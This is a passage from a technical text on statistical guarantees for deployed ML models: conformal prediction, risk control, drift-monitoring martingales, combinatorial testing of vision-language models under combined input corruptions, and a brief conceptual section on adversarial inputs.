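The set then contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. With 999 calibration cases and α = 10%, q is the 900th smallest score. With only eight cases, k is 9. There is no ninth score, so q is set to infinity and the set contains every possible answer.

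The guarantee needs exchangeability, which means that reordering the cases would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards from a shuffled deck, although each card drawn changes the odds for the next. The proof is an argument about ranks, as *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) presents it:

1. Let s₁, …, sₙ be the calibration scores and sₙ₊₁ the new case's score with its right answer.
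2. By exchangeability, sₙ₊₁ is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1.
3. The probability that its rank is k or lower is therefore k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α.
4. If its rank is k or lower, sₙ₊₁ is no larger than the k-th smallest of the other n scores, which is q.
5. The set contains every answer that scores q or less, so it contains the right one.

The guarantee does not depend on the quality of the model. A poor model has large errors on the calibration cases, which makes q and the prediction sets large.

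### When the set is too large to use

A conformal method abstains by returning a large set. Suppose calibration gives q = 0.7 for a weld inspection model like Renault's, so that the set contains every label with a probability of at least 30%. A weld with a 10% probability of being defective gets the set {sound}, and the system can act on it. If that probability is 45%, the set contains both labels, so the weld goes to an inspector. For numerical predictions, the developer can set a maximum interval width above which the system abstains. A doctor can use a predicted drop in blood pressure of 10 to 15 mmHg but not one of −10 to 40.

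However, the guarantee does not necessarily hold for the accepted cases alone. Suppose 500 of 1,000 welds get both labels and the other 500 get a single label, which is wrong for 100 of them. The sets contain the right answer for 900 of the 1,000 welds, as a 90% guarantee requires, but the risk on accepted inputs is 20%. In general, that risk can be as high as α divided by the acceptance rate. A developer who wants to limit the risk on accepted inputs should bound it directly, as Geifman and El-Yaniv do.

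### Losses other than a plain error

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend conformal prediction to any loss that has a maximum B and never rises as the system becomes more cautious. Let λ measure caution and let R̂(λ) be the average loss on the calibration cases. The method picks the smallest λ for which

(n/(n + 1)) R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α,

and the expected loss on a new case is then at most α. The second term treats the new case as if it were going to suffer the worst possible loss.

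One test used a model that outlines polyps in images of the gut. A more cautious setting marks more pixels, and the loss is the share of the polyp's pixels missed. With 1,000 calibration images and α = 10%, the average loss on the calibration images must be at most 9.91%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average loss on the remaining 781 images was 9.87%. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) identifies a small amount of permitted risk that the method leaves unused and adds a step that uses it.

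The risk on accepted inputs does not qualify as such a loss, because it can rise with the threshold, as it does in Doku's inversion zones. For losses that can rise, the same rule may give an expected loss arbitrarily close to the maximum. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, had already dealt with this case by testing each threshold as a hypothesis. One version works like this:

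1. List the thresholds before looking at the calibration data, starting with those most likely to be safe.
2. For each threshold, compute a p-value: the probability of seeing so few errors if the true risk were exactly at the target.
3. Go down the list and certify thresholds as long as the p-value is at most δ. Stop at the first failure.

With 10 errors in 1,000 accepted cases and a target error rate of 2%, the p-value is 0.010, so the threshold passes at δ = 5%. It would have failed if the developer had divided δ by 11. The developer doesn't need to divide δ, because an unsafe threshold can be certified only if the first unsafe one on the list passes, and the chance of that is at most δ.

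The order of the thresholds matters a great deal. If the first threshold is so strict that the model accepts only 100 cases and gets one wrong, the p-value is 0.40 and the procedure stops without certifying any threshold. It is better to start with a threshold that accepts enough cases to pass the test.

### From a guarantee to a decision

Suppose one of these methods guarantees an error rate of at most 5%. It is tempting to conclude that people may act on the next output, but that takes four premises:

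- The new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases.
- An error rate that holds on average over all cases also holds for this one.
- An error rate that holds on average over calibration sets also holds for the set the developer happens to have.
- The loss in the guarantee measures the harm that an error would do.

Exchangeability fails when conditions of use differ from those of the calibration data in a way that changes the scores. A developer with enough mostly daytime images could certify a 5% error limit for the day-and-night model described earlier, but the customer who drives half the time at night would still see a 16% error rate.

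A conformal guarantee can also fail when conditions stay the same. Ten landing approaches filmed at 100 frames each yield 1,000 images, but the frames from one approach resemble each other more than they resemble frames from a new approach. The developer therefore has effectively ten independent cases, and a 95% guarantee needs at least 19.

If the developer knows how the conditions will change, weighting the calibration data can partly correct for the change. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) shows how to do this for covariate shift, by weighting each calibration score according to how common such inputs will be in use relative to the calibration set. Suppose 950 of 1,000 calibration images show daytime and 50 show night, but the customer's mix will be half and half. Each day image then gets a weight of 0.5/0.95 ≈ 0.53 and each night image a weight of 0.5/0.05 = 10. *Group-Weighted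 Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves a guarantee for this kind of change, in which only the mix of groups shifts. But the 50 night images now carry half of the total weight, and for estimating an average, the 1,000 weighted images are only as informative as about 190 unweighted ones. Weighting also cannot help with a condition that is missing from the calibration set.

### The average patient and this patient

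A guarantee that holds on average may not hold for a particular individual. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor who predicts a range for how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. This would happen if 4% of patients were under 25 and the ranges were right for 99% of the rest.

When inputs vary continuously, no method can give a useful 95% guarantee that holds for every possible patient and every distribution of the data. Barber and colleagues restate a known proof that a method with such a guarantee must return ranges of infinite expected length for almost every input. The calibration data almost certainly contain no patient with exactly the same characteristics as the new one, so they can't rule out that the outcome behaves quite differently for that patient. Only a range that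 allows for every outcome is therefore safe.

Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to achieve this is to require 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the misses fell in one group of 10%, its miss rate would be 0.5/10 = 5%. They prove that no method can do much better if the guarantee must hold for every possible group of that size.

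How much wider the ranges become depends on the errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, 99.5% ranges are only 43% wider than 95% ranges, which may be tolerable. If extreme errors are frequent, the 99.5% ranges can be far wider. The minimum number of calibration cases also rises from 19 to 199, and to 1,999 for groups that make up 1% of cases.

Conformal prediction can guarantee coverage for each group if the groups are named in advance. The simplest method, Mondrian conformal prediction, computes a separate q for each group, for example one for day and one for night. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends it to groups that overlap. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) achieves exact coverage for any finite list of groups and also handles specified shifts in the inputs. In the experiments of *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025),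 that method's prediction sets were considerably larger than necessary. As with multicalibration, groups that were not named in advance have no coverage guarantee.

### One calibration set among many

The conformal guarantee holds on average over calibration sets as well as new cases. A developer has only one calibration set, and its coverage may fall below the target. With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, the true coverage varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, and nearly half of all sets give less than 90%. With 999 cases, the standard deviation is about 1 percentage point.

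This premise is the easiest of the four to repair. The remedy is a guarantee that holds for all but a small share δ of calibration sets, which *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) calls training-conditional. The bounds of Geifman and El-Yaniv and of Learn then Test already have this form. For conformal prediction with 999 calibration cases, using roughly the 915th smallest score as the threshold instead of the 900th gives at least 90% coverage with about 95% of calibration sets.

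### Missing a tenth of every tumour, or one tumour in ten

A statistical guarantee limits only the loss it was defined for. A guarantee that a system misses at most 10% of a tumour's pixels on average can hold whether the system misses a thin rim of every tumour or all of one tumour in ten. The average loss is the same in both cases, but the difference would matter to a surgeon.

Sometimes a better loss is easy to write. *Training-Aware Risk Control for Intensity Modulated Radiation Therapies Quality Assurance* (2025) concerns software that predicts how closely a radiotherapy machine will deliver a planned dose. The harmful mistake is to pass a bad plan, so the paper's loss penalises a predicted range only if the whole range lies above the 95% pass mark when the true value is below it. When the worst cases matter most, *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) can bound the average loss over the worst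 share of cases, though it still requires exchangeability and a loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), many losses for systems that act have no setting for the developer to adjust, so its method adjusts how the system chooses its actions.

Even with all four repairs, the guarantee applies to a rule for accepting outputs, not to any single output. The guarantee is that following the rule, under conditions like those of the calibration data, will cause no more than a stated amount of a stated harm. This is often the right kind of claim for an operational envelope, which is also a rule for many cases. Exchangeability is the weak point, because it concerns future data and no calculation on past data can establish it.

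### Alarms that stay valid under constant checking

Developers can at least watch for signs that the assumption has failed. An ordinary statistical test is poorly suited to this because each run adds another chance of a false alarm. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run on fresh data every week, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test that can run after every case. It computes an upper bound U on the model's error rate in the original conditions and, after t cases in service, a lower bound L_t on the average error rate so far. The alarm sounds when

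L_t > U + ε,

where ε is the increase that the developer is willing to tolerate. The lower bounds are wide enough to hold at all times simultaneously, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, however long the test runs.

In one of the paper's experiments, a network that reads handwritten digits was given images with various distortions, and the tolerance ε was 10 points. Only shifting the digits sideways or up and down was consistently harmful, although to a person it looks like the mildest distortion. Another experiment added three levels of fog to small photographs and tracked how often a prediction set contained the right answer. Only the heaviest fog consistently lowered that rate by more than the tolerated 5 points. A monitor that reacts to any change in the images would have raised alarms for the harmless distortions too.

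The test requires the right answers for at least some cases in service, though they may arrive late. It also tracks an average since the start, which can hide a recent change. If a model errs on 5% of its first 30,000 cases and on 25% from then on, the running average takes another 10,000 cases to reach 10%. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a variant that starts a new test at every step, which reacts faster but will eventually give a false alarm. For a related procedure, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay is shorter for larger increases in loss.

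Calibration needs to be monitored separately from accuracy, since a model's probabilities can drift while its accuracy holds steady. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) monitors calibration with a test that is also valid at all times. The test detected changes about as often as the best alternatives, but took substantially longer when the drift was local. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) monitors the calibration slope of credit risk models.

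### Betting against exchangeability

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, test the assumption itself, using a technique called a conformal test martingale. Each new case gets a p-value, which is roughly the share of cases so far with a score at least as large. If the cases are exchangeable, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that they will be small. After each case, the wealth changes by a factor of

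1 − (p − 0.5).

A p-value of 0.05 multiplies it by 1.45 and one of 0.9 by 0.6. Under exchangeability the factor averages 1, so the gambler cannot expect to gain, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches 100 is at most 1/100. If every new case had a p-value of 0.05, it would pass 100 after 13 cases. (The full method spreads the wealth over several bets, including one that p-values will be large.)

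The plain martingale also raises alarms for harmless changes. Prinster and colleagues therefore reweight the calibration scores when the mix of inputs changes, much as in the day-and-night example, and run a second martingale that tracks only the inputs. If only the input martingale rises, the reweighted one has adapted to the change and no alarm is needed. If both rise, the inputs have changed too much for reweighting to correct. If only the reweighted one rises, the relation between inputs and correct answers has probably changed. On medical spending data, a harmless change set off the plain martingale but not the reweighted one.

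They also measured how many cases each method needed to detect a harmful change in the relation between inputs and answers.

| Dataset | Martingale, 1% chance of any false alarm | Podkopaev and Ramdas, same limit | Martingale, one false alarm per 20,000 cases | Podkopaev and Ramdas, same limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
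| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The martingale was more than three times as fast under the strict limit on false alarms, but it lost most of that advantage under the looser limit. It also responds to any change in the scores that its weights do not explain, while the other test responds only to evidence that errors have become more frequent. The main theorem assumes that cases may depend on which earlier cases occurred, but not on their order. Early versions of the paper omitted this assumption. Prinster and colleagues have since added it and say that their experiments are unaffected.

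The assumptions behind a monitor can fail too. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models that forecast 96 steps ahead and issue a new forecast at every step. The outcomes for two consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 values, so their scores are far from exchangeable. In a simulation where nothing changed, a martingale set to allow a 5% false alarm rate should have raised an alarm in at most about 3 of 60 runs. It raised one in 2 or 3 runs when the outcomes did not overlap, but in 58 or 59 when they did.

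On real data such as electricity use and traffic, the martingale raised an alarm in all 180 runs. Keeping only every 96th score cut the share of alarms from around 65% to around 4%, but a monitor that uses one score in 96 will be slower to detect a real change. Models that keep learning in service are also harder to monitor. The one Han and colleagues tested adapted to a lasting change within 96 steps, so its errors soon looked normal again. The errors of an unadapted copy stayed high and could still have triggered an alarm.

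### Few labels, or none

True labels are often expensive to collect. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the need for them by using a second model to label most cases. The method uses the few true labels to measure how much the second model's labels bias the estimated error rate, then subtracts that bias. The limit on false alarms therefore holds no matter how inaccurate the second model is, though a more accurate one leads to earlier alarms.

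At each time step, the monitor received one labelled and 15 unlabelled images. Noise in the images increased gradually, and the true risk crossed the limit at step 600. The new method raised the alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for a monitor that used only the labelled images. A monitor with no labels never raised one. On a language model that answered questions, the risk crossed the limit at step 280, and the new method raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for the monitor that used only labelled data. The gain was modest in both tests, and both allowed a 25% probability of a false alarm, which many operators would find too high.

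Before deployment, a prospective user may have plenty of data but no labels. In *Suitability Filter*, Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) test whether a model's accuracy on such data is lower than on the developer's test set by more than a set margin. They use labelled data to fit a simple formula that uses 12 signals, such as confidence and energy score, to predict whether the model is right. The average of these predictions over a dataset is an estimate of the model's accuracy on it. The test assumes that the model is unsuitable and returns "suitable" only if the estimates are strong evidence against that assumption. Otherwise it returns "inconclusive".

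Pouget and colleagues ran nearly 29,000 trials on satellite images from different years and regions, with m = 0. In about 8,400 of them, accuracy on the user's data was more than 3 points lower, and the filter never returned "suitable". It sometimes wrongly returned "suitable" when the drop was smaller. When accuracy was more than 3 points higher, it returned "suitable" at least 80% of the time.

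This record is better than the theory behind it. The limit on false approvals holds only if the formula's predictions are calibrated on the user's data, and nobody can check that without labels. Pouget and colleagues suggest labelling a small sample and correcting the margin:

m′ = m + Δ_test − Δ_user,

where each Δ is the estimated accuracy minus the true accuracy. If m is 3 points and the formula overestimates accuracy by 1 point on the test set and 4 on the user's sample, m′ is 0, and the user's estimated accuracy has to match the test set's. The trials did not include this correction.

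The filter also covers only changes in the inputs, so it would not reliably detect the problem when the medical test moves to a population where the disease is rare. It evaluates average accuracy over a whole dataset, so a model that passes can still fail on every image taken at night. Pouget and colleagues exclude safety-critical uses that depend on each case being right.

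## Combinations of conditions that were never tested

Suppose a calibration set includes night images and rainy images but no images of rainy nights. Nobody has measured the model's error rate on rainy nights, and it may be much higher than the separate results for night and rain suggest. An operational envelope that sets a separate range for each condition would still include rainy nights.

### What an interaction effect is

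An interaction effect is a change in performance under a combination of conditions that the separate effects of those conditions do not predict. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from a simulated street. A network had to find a car and a pedestrian in scenes that differed only in the type of car, its colour and the colour of the pedestrian's trousers. It found both when the car and trousers were blue. When both were white, it missed the car. With a different type of car, also white, it found the car but missed the pedestrian, so a rule against white cars would not describe these errors.

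Real accidents can also involve several conditions at once. In *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024) cite a camera that failed to recognise a white truck against its background. They add that the usual test standard for critical aviation software does not suit neural networks. The standard requires tests to exercise the conditions and decisions in the code, but testers can exercise all of a network's code without learning how it responds to a rare input.

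Whether a result counts as an interaction depends on how the tester predicts the combined effect. Suppose a model is right on 100% of clear images, 60% of blurred images and 50% of images with glare. Adding the two losses, 40 and 50 points, predicts 10% accuracy on images with both. Multiplying the two rates, as if blur and glare acted independently, predicts 30%. If the measured accuracy is 20%, the combination does less harm than adding predicts but more than multiplying predicts.

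*Modality Fault Lines* (2026) uses the additive prediction for models that handle several kinds of input, such as text and images. In all 16 of its estimates, damaging several inputs at once did less harm than the sum of the separate losses, though five were not statistically significant. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), which tests models that control robots, uses independence as the baseline, so their results are not directly comparable.

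Interactions can also mislead an engineer looking for the cause of a failure. *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?* (2026) describes a case in which a robot worked with both poor lighting and a disturbed camera view. Correcting only the lighting would have lowered the risk of failure by an estimated 0.04, correcting only the view by 0.19, and correcting both by 0.86. Either disturbance alone was enough to cause most of the failures, so an engineer who corrected one at a time might have concluded that neither mattered much.

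### Counting combinations

With ten factors at four levels each, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 full combinations. Measuring an error rate for each on 1,000 images would take over a billion tests. But there are only 45 pairs of factors, each with 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of levels, which makes 720 two-factor combinations. There are 7,680 three-factor combinations.

Combination coverage is the share of possible combinations that appear in a dataset. For combinations of t values,

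coverage = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|,

where Dᵗ is the set of combinations in the data and Uᵗ the set of all valid ones. A covering array is a short list of tests that includes every combination of values for any t factors. Take three factors with two values each, which have 12 pairs of values.

| Test | One change at a time | Covering array for pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | day, dry, asphalt | day, dry, asphalt |
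| 2 | night, dry, asphalt | day, rain, concrete |
| 3 | day, rain, asphalt | night, dry, concrete |
| 4 | day, dry, concrete | night, rain, asphalt |

The array has the same pattern as one that Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) give for operating systems, processors and network protocols. Both lists have four tests and include every value, but the first covers only 9 of the 12 pairs, missing night with rain, night with concrete, and rain with concrete. The array covers all 12. Neither list includes a rainy night on concrete, so neither would reveal a fault that needs all three conditions.

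To compare operation with training, Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced a version based on set difference:

share of unseen combinations = |Tᵗ \ Sᵗ| / |Tᵗ|,

where Tᵗ contains the combinations met in operation and Sᵗ those in the training data. Suppose the left-hand list is the training data, and the vehicle then drives on asphalt on a dry day and on a rainy night. Those two drives contain six pairs of values, of which only night with rain is new, so the share is 1/6. The measure records only whether a combination occurs. A pair with one training image counts as much as a pair with thousands, and a daily condition counts as much as a yearly one.

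Testers settle for small combinations because failures in ordinary software have been found to depend on only a few conditions. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) counted the conditions needed to trigger each of 329 reported errors in a NASA data system and compared the results with earlier studies. No failure in any of the systems needed more than six conditions. Testing all pairs would have revealed 97% of the flaws behind 109 medical device recalls. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards institute NIST, calls this pattern the interaction rule. It recommends testing all combinations of four to six values for very strong assurance, though this does not guarantee finding every defect.

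### Rotated digits

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test of combination coverage on a learned model. The researchers trained a network on 9,000 upright images of handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether its shape contains a closed loop, the average pixel value, and the image's position on a second network's map of the images. They counted an image as covered if all six pairs of its factor values also appeared among the upright images.

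| Rotation | Covered images | Accuracy | Uncovered images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 9,839 | 96% | 161 | 81% |
| 30° | 9,625 | 76% | 375 | 51% |
| 45° | 8,317 | 49% | 1,683 | 18% |
| 60° | 7,874 | 31% | 2,126 | 10% |
| 90° | 6,848 | 21% | 3,152 | 9% |

The network did much worse on images with an unseen pair, so coverage can identify difficult cases. But its accuracy fell from 99% on upright images to 21% on images rotated 90 degrees whose pairs were all covered. At 30 degrees, about 93% of its errors were on covered images, so a monitor that rejected every uncovered image would have missed those errors.

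Coverage depends on the chosen factors. Rotating an image hardly changes its average pixel value and doesn't change the digit or its loops, so only its position on the map changes much. When Cody and colleagues left out that factor, they found no correlation between coverage and error. A monitor based on these factors also couldn't run as described, because it would need to know the digit, which the network is supposed to find.

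Cody and colleagues present their results as a rebuttal of critics who had found no link between coverage and error. They linked accuracy to the share of training pairs missing from the rotated images, which rose steadily from 4% at 15 degrees to 28% at 90. For an operational envelope, the share of pairs in the rotated images that are missing from training is more relevant. That share was 7% at both 15 and 75 degrees, although accuracy was 95% at 15 degrees and 20% at 75.

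Training on more varied data helped. A network trained at 0, 15 and 30 degrees left uncovered 232 of 30,000 test images at 30, 45 and 60 degrees, compared with 1,337 for a network trained only at 15 degrees. It was also more accurate on the images it covered, at 85% compared with 75% for the other network. But it had a third more training images and had trained on one of the three test angles, so better coverage may not be the main reason for its higher accuracy.

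### Predicting combinations from single and paired tests

Testing every pair is feasible, so testers would like to use the results to predict accuracy under three or more disturbances. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TESTIFAI*, begin with a check for independence. If a model is right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time under three separate disturbances, independence predicts 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% under the first two and 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% under all three. For each combination the tester computes

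z = (measured − predicted) / √(predicted × (1 − predicted) / N),

where N is the number of test cases. With 1,000 cases and a measured accuracy of 66% where independence predicts 72%, z is −4.2. Chance alone rarely takes z beyond 2 in either direction, so this departure signals an interaction. The full check adds up the squares of z over all combinations and compares the total with a chi-squared distribution.

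The check needs a correction when the model also errs on undisturbed inputs. An object detector in the experiments was 82.2% accurate without any disturbance. Two disturbances with no effect would leave that accuracy unchanged, but multiplication predicts 0.822² = 67.6%, so the check would wrongly indicate an interaction. Dividing each rate by the undisturbed accuracy before multiplying removes this error. Accuracy can also exceed the prediction because some images are hard under any disturbance. If the detector fails on the same 20 of 100 images under blur, under glare and under both, its accuracy is 80% in all three cases, but independence predicts 64% under both.

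For disturbances that do interact, the TestifAI program learns the pattern from data. With three disturbances at five strengths each, there are 216 possible tests, including those that leave out one or more disturbances. The program runs the 91 tests with at most two disturbances and uses the results to train a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict the other 125. This reduced the number of model runs by 58%, and on one task by 83% when the program also stopped each test once its result had settled.

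Arif and colleagues tried this on five tasks, including traffic signs and pairs of questions. More than 90% of the predictions were within 10 percentage points of the true accuracy. That figure includes the 91 tests the forest had trained on, so up to about one in six of the predictions for untested combinations could have been off by more than 10 points. Where all three disturbances were at strength 3 or more, the predicted average accuracy was wrong by up to 10.9 points. Arif and colleagues also used some real results with three disturbances to choose the forest's settings, which may have improved its predictions.

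With four disturbances, predictions based on tests of single disturbances and pairs had about the same average error as with three. Arif and colleagues warn that the method can fail when an effect appears only under three or more disturbances at once, and recommend testing some of those combinations if testers suspect such an effect. An error of 10 points is too large to set the limits of a safety-critical envelope, but the predictions can help a tester decide which combinations to measure.

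### Questions that passed every single test

An average can hide a new failure. Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, give an example with four questions about photographs.

| Question | Photograph changed | Wording changed | Both changed, model A | Both changed, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | wrong |
| 2 | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| 3 | wrong | right | right | right |
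| 4 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Both models answer half the questions correctly when the two inputs change together. But model B gets question 1 wrong, though it was the only question model B answered correctly when each input changed alone.

Wan and Wang therefore tracked individual questions across conditions. They took 1,500 questions from three public datasets and altered each photograph in 20 ways, by applying blur, noise, compression, brightness changes or contrast changes at four strengths. They also altered each question's wording in 20 ways, by adding typing errors, swapping letters for neighbouring keys, substituting misread characters, or changing the spacing or capital letters. Combining every photograph with every wording gave 400 joint conditions per question. The wording changes left numbers, negations and question words alone, and two people checked 300 altered questions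 and found that all of them kept their meaning.

Four models answered all versions, giving 2.6 million answers in total. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "Black" when only the photograph was slightly blurred or only the question contained misread characters, but answered "Brown" when both changes were present.

| Model | Questions that passed all 40 single-change tests | Of these, failed at least one joint condition | Share of joint records that failed | Failed elsewhere after passing the 25 strongest combinations |
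|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 145 | 61.4% | 1.05% | 42.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 550 | 21.3% | 0.30% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 540 | 28.7% | 0.51% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 658 | 25.8% | 0.42% | 11.4% |

For Qwen2.5-VL, 1,111 of 216,000 joint records failed. The failures were concentrated in 155 questions, about seven each, whereas failures spread at random would have affected about 87% of the questions. Even so, with 400 conditions per question, this low failure rate affected more than a quarter of them.

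Someone who asks one of these questions once, under a combination picked at random, has about a 0.5% chance of getting a wrong answer. The 28.7% figure matters if the model must answer the same question correctly under every combination in Wan and Wang's library. Adding more conditions to the library could raise this figure but not lower it. Neither figure is an error rate in service, because real disturbances do not occur equally often.

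Tests of the 25 strongest combinations missed about 40% of the affected questions for Qwen2.5-VL and 37% for Qwen3-VL. Of the questions that passed all 100 combinations with equal strengths, 8.1% and 7.0% still failed under other combinations. The strongest change is not always the hardest, partly because the program drew the changes at each level separately. A level 3 edit can alter different letters from a level 4 edit, and a photograph can become brighter at one level and darker at the next.

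When Wan and Wang reran every joint failure of the two Qwen models, about 90% failed again, while fewer than 1% of the matching passes turned into failures. They also reviewed 71 failures on questions that had failed only once, where a grading mistake would matter most, and judged 57 valid. The main limitation is that the models tested have only 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models might give quite different percentages.

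Testers can find more failures with a limited number of tests if they know where other models fail. The next table gives the share of affected questions that 25 joint tests per question found.

| How the tests were chosen | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Covering array for pairs | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest combinations first | 65% | 68% |
| Combinations on which the other three models failed most often | 80% | 80% |

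The last method takes little compute only if the developer already has the other models' results. Collecting them from scratch would take more than 300,000 model runs. The developer still has to test the envelope again when the model changes, because results from one model can't replace testing another. Qwen2.5-VL answered 385 questions correctly in all 441 versions, but Qwen3-VL, which is newer and generally more accurate, failed at least one version of 20% of those questions.

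### Does the interaction rule hold for learned models?

In ordinary software, a faulty combination of conditions usually fails whenever it occurs, so one test can reveal it. A learned model may fail on only a small share of the cases where a combination occurs. In M3-Test, blur combined with neighbouring-key errors was the worst pair of disturbances for both Qwen models, but it caused failures in only 4.0% and 2.4% of the cases that had passed each change alone. A single test of that pair would almost certainly pass, so testers need enough cases of each combination to estimate its error rate.

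Kuhn and colleagues (2004) also assume that testers can divide continuous variables into classes in which all values behave alike. Strength levels do not meet this assumption. Among the affected Qwen2.5-VL questions that did not fail under the strongest combinations, more than half failed with the photograph at level 4 and the wording at level 3.

The number of factors in an interaction depends on how the tester lists them. Wan and Wang's covering arrays treat the kind and strength of each change as separate factors, four in all. With the factors listed this way, 25 tests cover every pair of values, but they missed nearly half of the affected questions. If each altered photograph is instead one value of a single factor, and each altered wording one value of another, every failure in the library involves just two factors. But covering all pairs then takes all 400 tests, so the rule that few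 factors cause nearly all failures can be true without reducing the number of tests needed.

TestifAI gives the rule some support, since tests of one and two disturbances predicted average accuracy under three and four fairly well. M3-Test shows that such predictions do not extend to individual inputs. Pairwise tests are a reasonable way to look for combinations with a high error rate, but passing them does not show that a particular input is safe under the untested combinations. Covering arrays also leave out any factor that nobody listed, such as the unusual road closures that robotaxis have met.

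### Extrapolating from one factor at a time

Sometimes the only data available come from changing one factor at a time. In general, such data cannot determine an interaction. Suppose an outcome is

y = x₁ + x₂ + c x₁x₂,

and every experiment sets either x₁ or x₂ to zero. The last term is then always zero, so the data fit every value of c equally well.

In August 2026, Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, showed that extrapolation is possible under further assumptions. Their model has the form

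Y = Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σₖ gₖ(βₖ · x + hₖ(ε)).

The functions fⱼ describe the separate effects of the factors, the functions gₖ describe the interactions, and ε is random noise. The weights βₖ combine the factors into a single number. Extrapolation is possible because the noise is inside gₖ.

In the simple case Y = g(x₁ + x₂ + ε), x₁ and x₂ are doses of two drugs, each between 0 and 1, and ε is noise. One drug alone can never bring x₁ + x₂ above 1, but noise sometimes adds 1 or more. The most extreme responses to one drug therefore show how g behaves at 2, the value that full doses of both drugs would reach. This works only if noise affects the response in the same way as an extra dose.

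The general proof needs more assumptions. The noise must be able to push the input of each gₖ arbitrarily far in both directions, and more noise must always raise the interaction part of the outcome. Each interaction must involve at least two factors, and no two interactions may involve the same set of factors. Noise must enter different interactions in sufficiently different ways, or two models can match on all the single-factor data but differ on the combinations. The proof excludes polynomial gₖ, including the quadratic functions that produce a product term like the one above. The neural networks used in practice do not enforce all these assumptions.

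Šola and colleagues tested the method on two collections of cancer drug experiments, training on single drugs and predicting the effects of combinations. They compared it with an additive model, which assumes that the drugs do not interact.

| Collection | Single-drug measurements | Combination measurements | Mean squared error, new method | Mean squared error, additive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
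| O'Neil | 11,856 | 358,560 | 1.05 | 1.68 |
| ALMANAC | 1,363,939 | 2,045,907 | 0.82 | 0.73 |

The new method was clearly better on the O'Neil data, but the additive model was better on ALMANAC, even though ALMANAC has a far larger training set. The errors were also large in absolute terms. An error of 1.05 means that predictions were typically off by about one standard deviation of the single-drug responses. In a separate test on settings for training neural networks, the new method had the lowest error on seven of eight tasks.

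Only the measurements of drug combinations showed which model suited which collection of drugs. Likewise, a developer who extrapolates an envelope from single-factor tests has to measure at least some combinations of conditions before relying on the envelope.

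## Inputs chosen by an adversary

The weather produces untested combinations of conditions by chance, and these are a problem because there are so many of them. An adversary deliberately chooses inputs on which the model fails. Suppose a filter for illegal images misses one in 1,000 of them in testing. Someone who finds a single image that the filter misses can upload it repeatedly, and the error rate on those uploads is 100%. The test result was accurate, but it is an average over inputs that arrive by chance, so it sets no limit on the error rate for inputs that someone picks because the model gets them wrong. Guarantees that assume exchangeability don't hold for such inputs, for the same reason.

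Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, tested SelectiveNet, a neural network trained to abstain when unsure, on handwritten letters. It rejected 21% of ordinary lower-case letters, with an error rate of 0.02%. When half the test images were capitals, which it had never seen, it rejected 46% and the error rate was still only 0.81%. In a third test, half the images were near-copies of eight letters that a classifier had misread. SelectiveNet rejected 24% of the images, hardly more than with ordinary letters, and the reported error rate was 77%. (The other half were ordinary letters, which the network reads almost perfectly, so the 77% presumably refers to the copies alone.)

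Inputs chosen by an adversary can also meet every stated operating condition. An adversarial example, in the usual sense, is an ordinary input with small changes that a person would not notice but that make the model err. If someone alters a runway image this way, the aircraft is still inside the landing cone and the image's brightness hardly changes, so a rule on position or brightness would accept the image.

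### Detectors that failed

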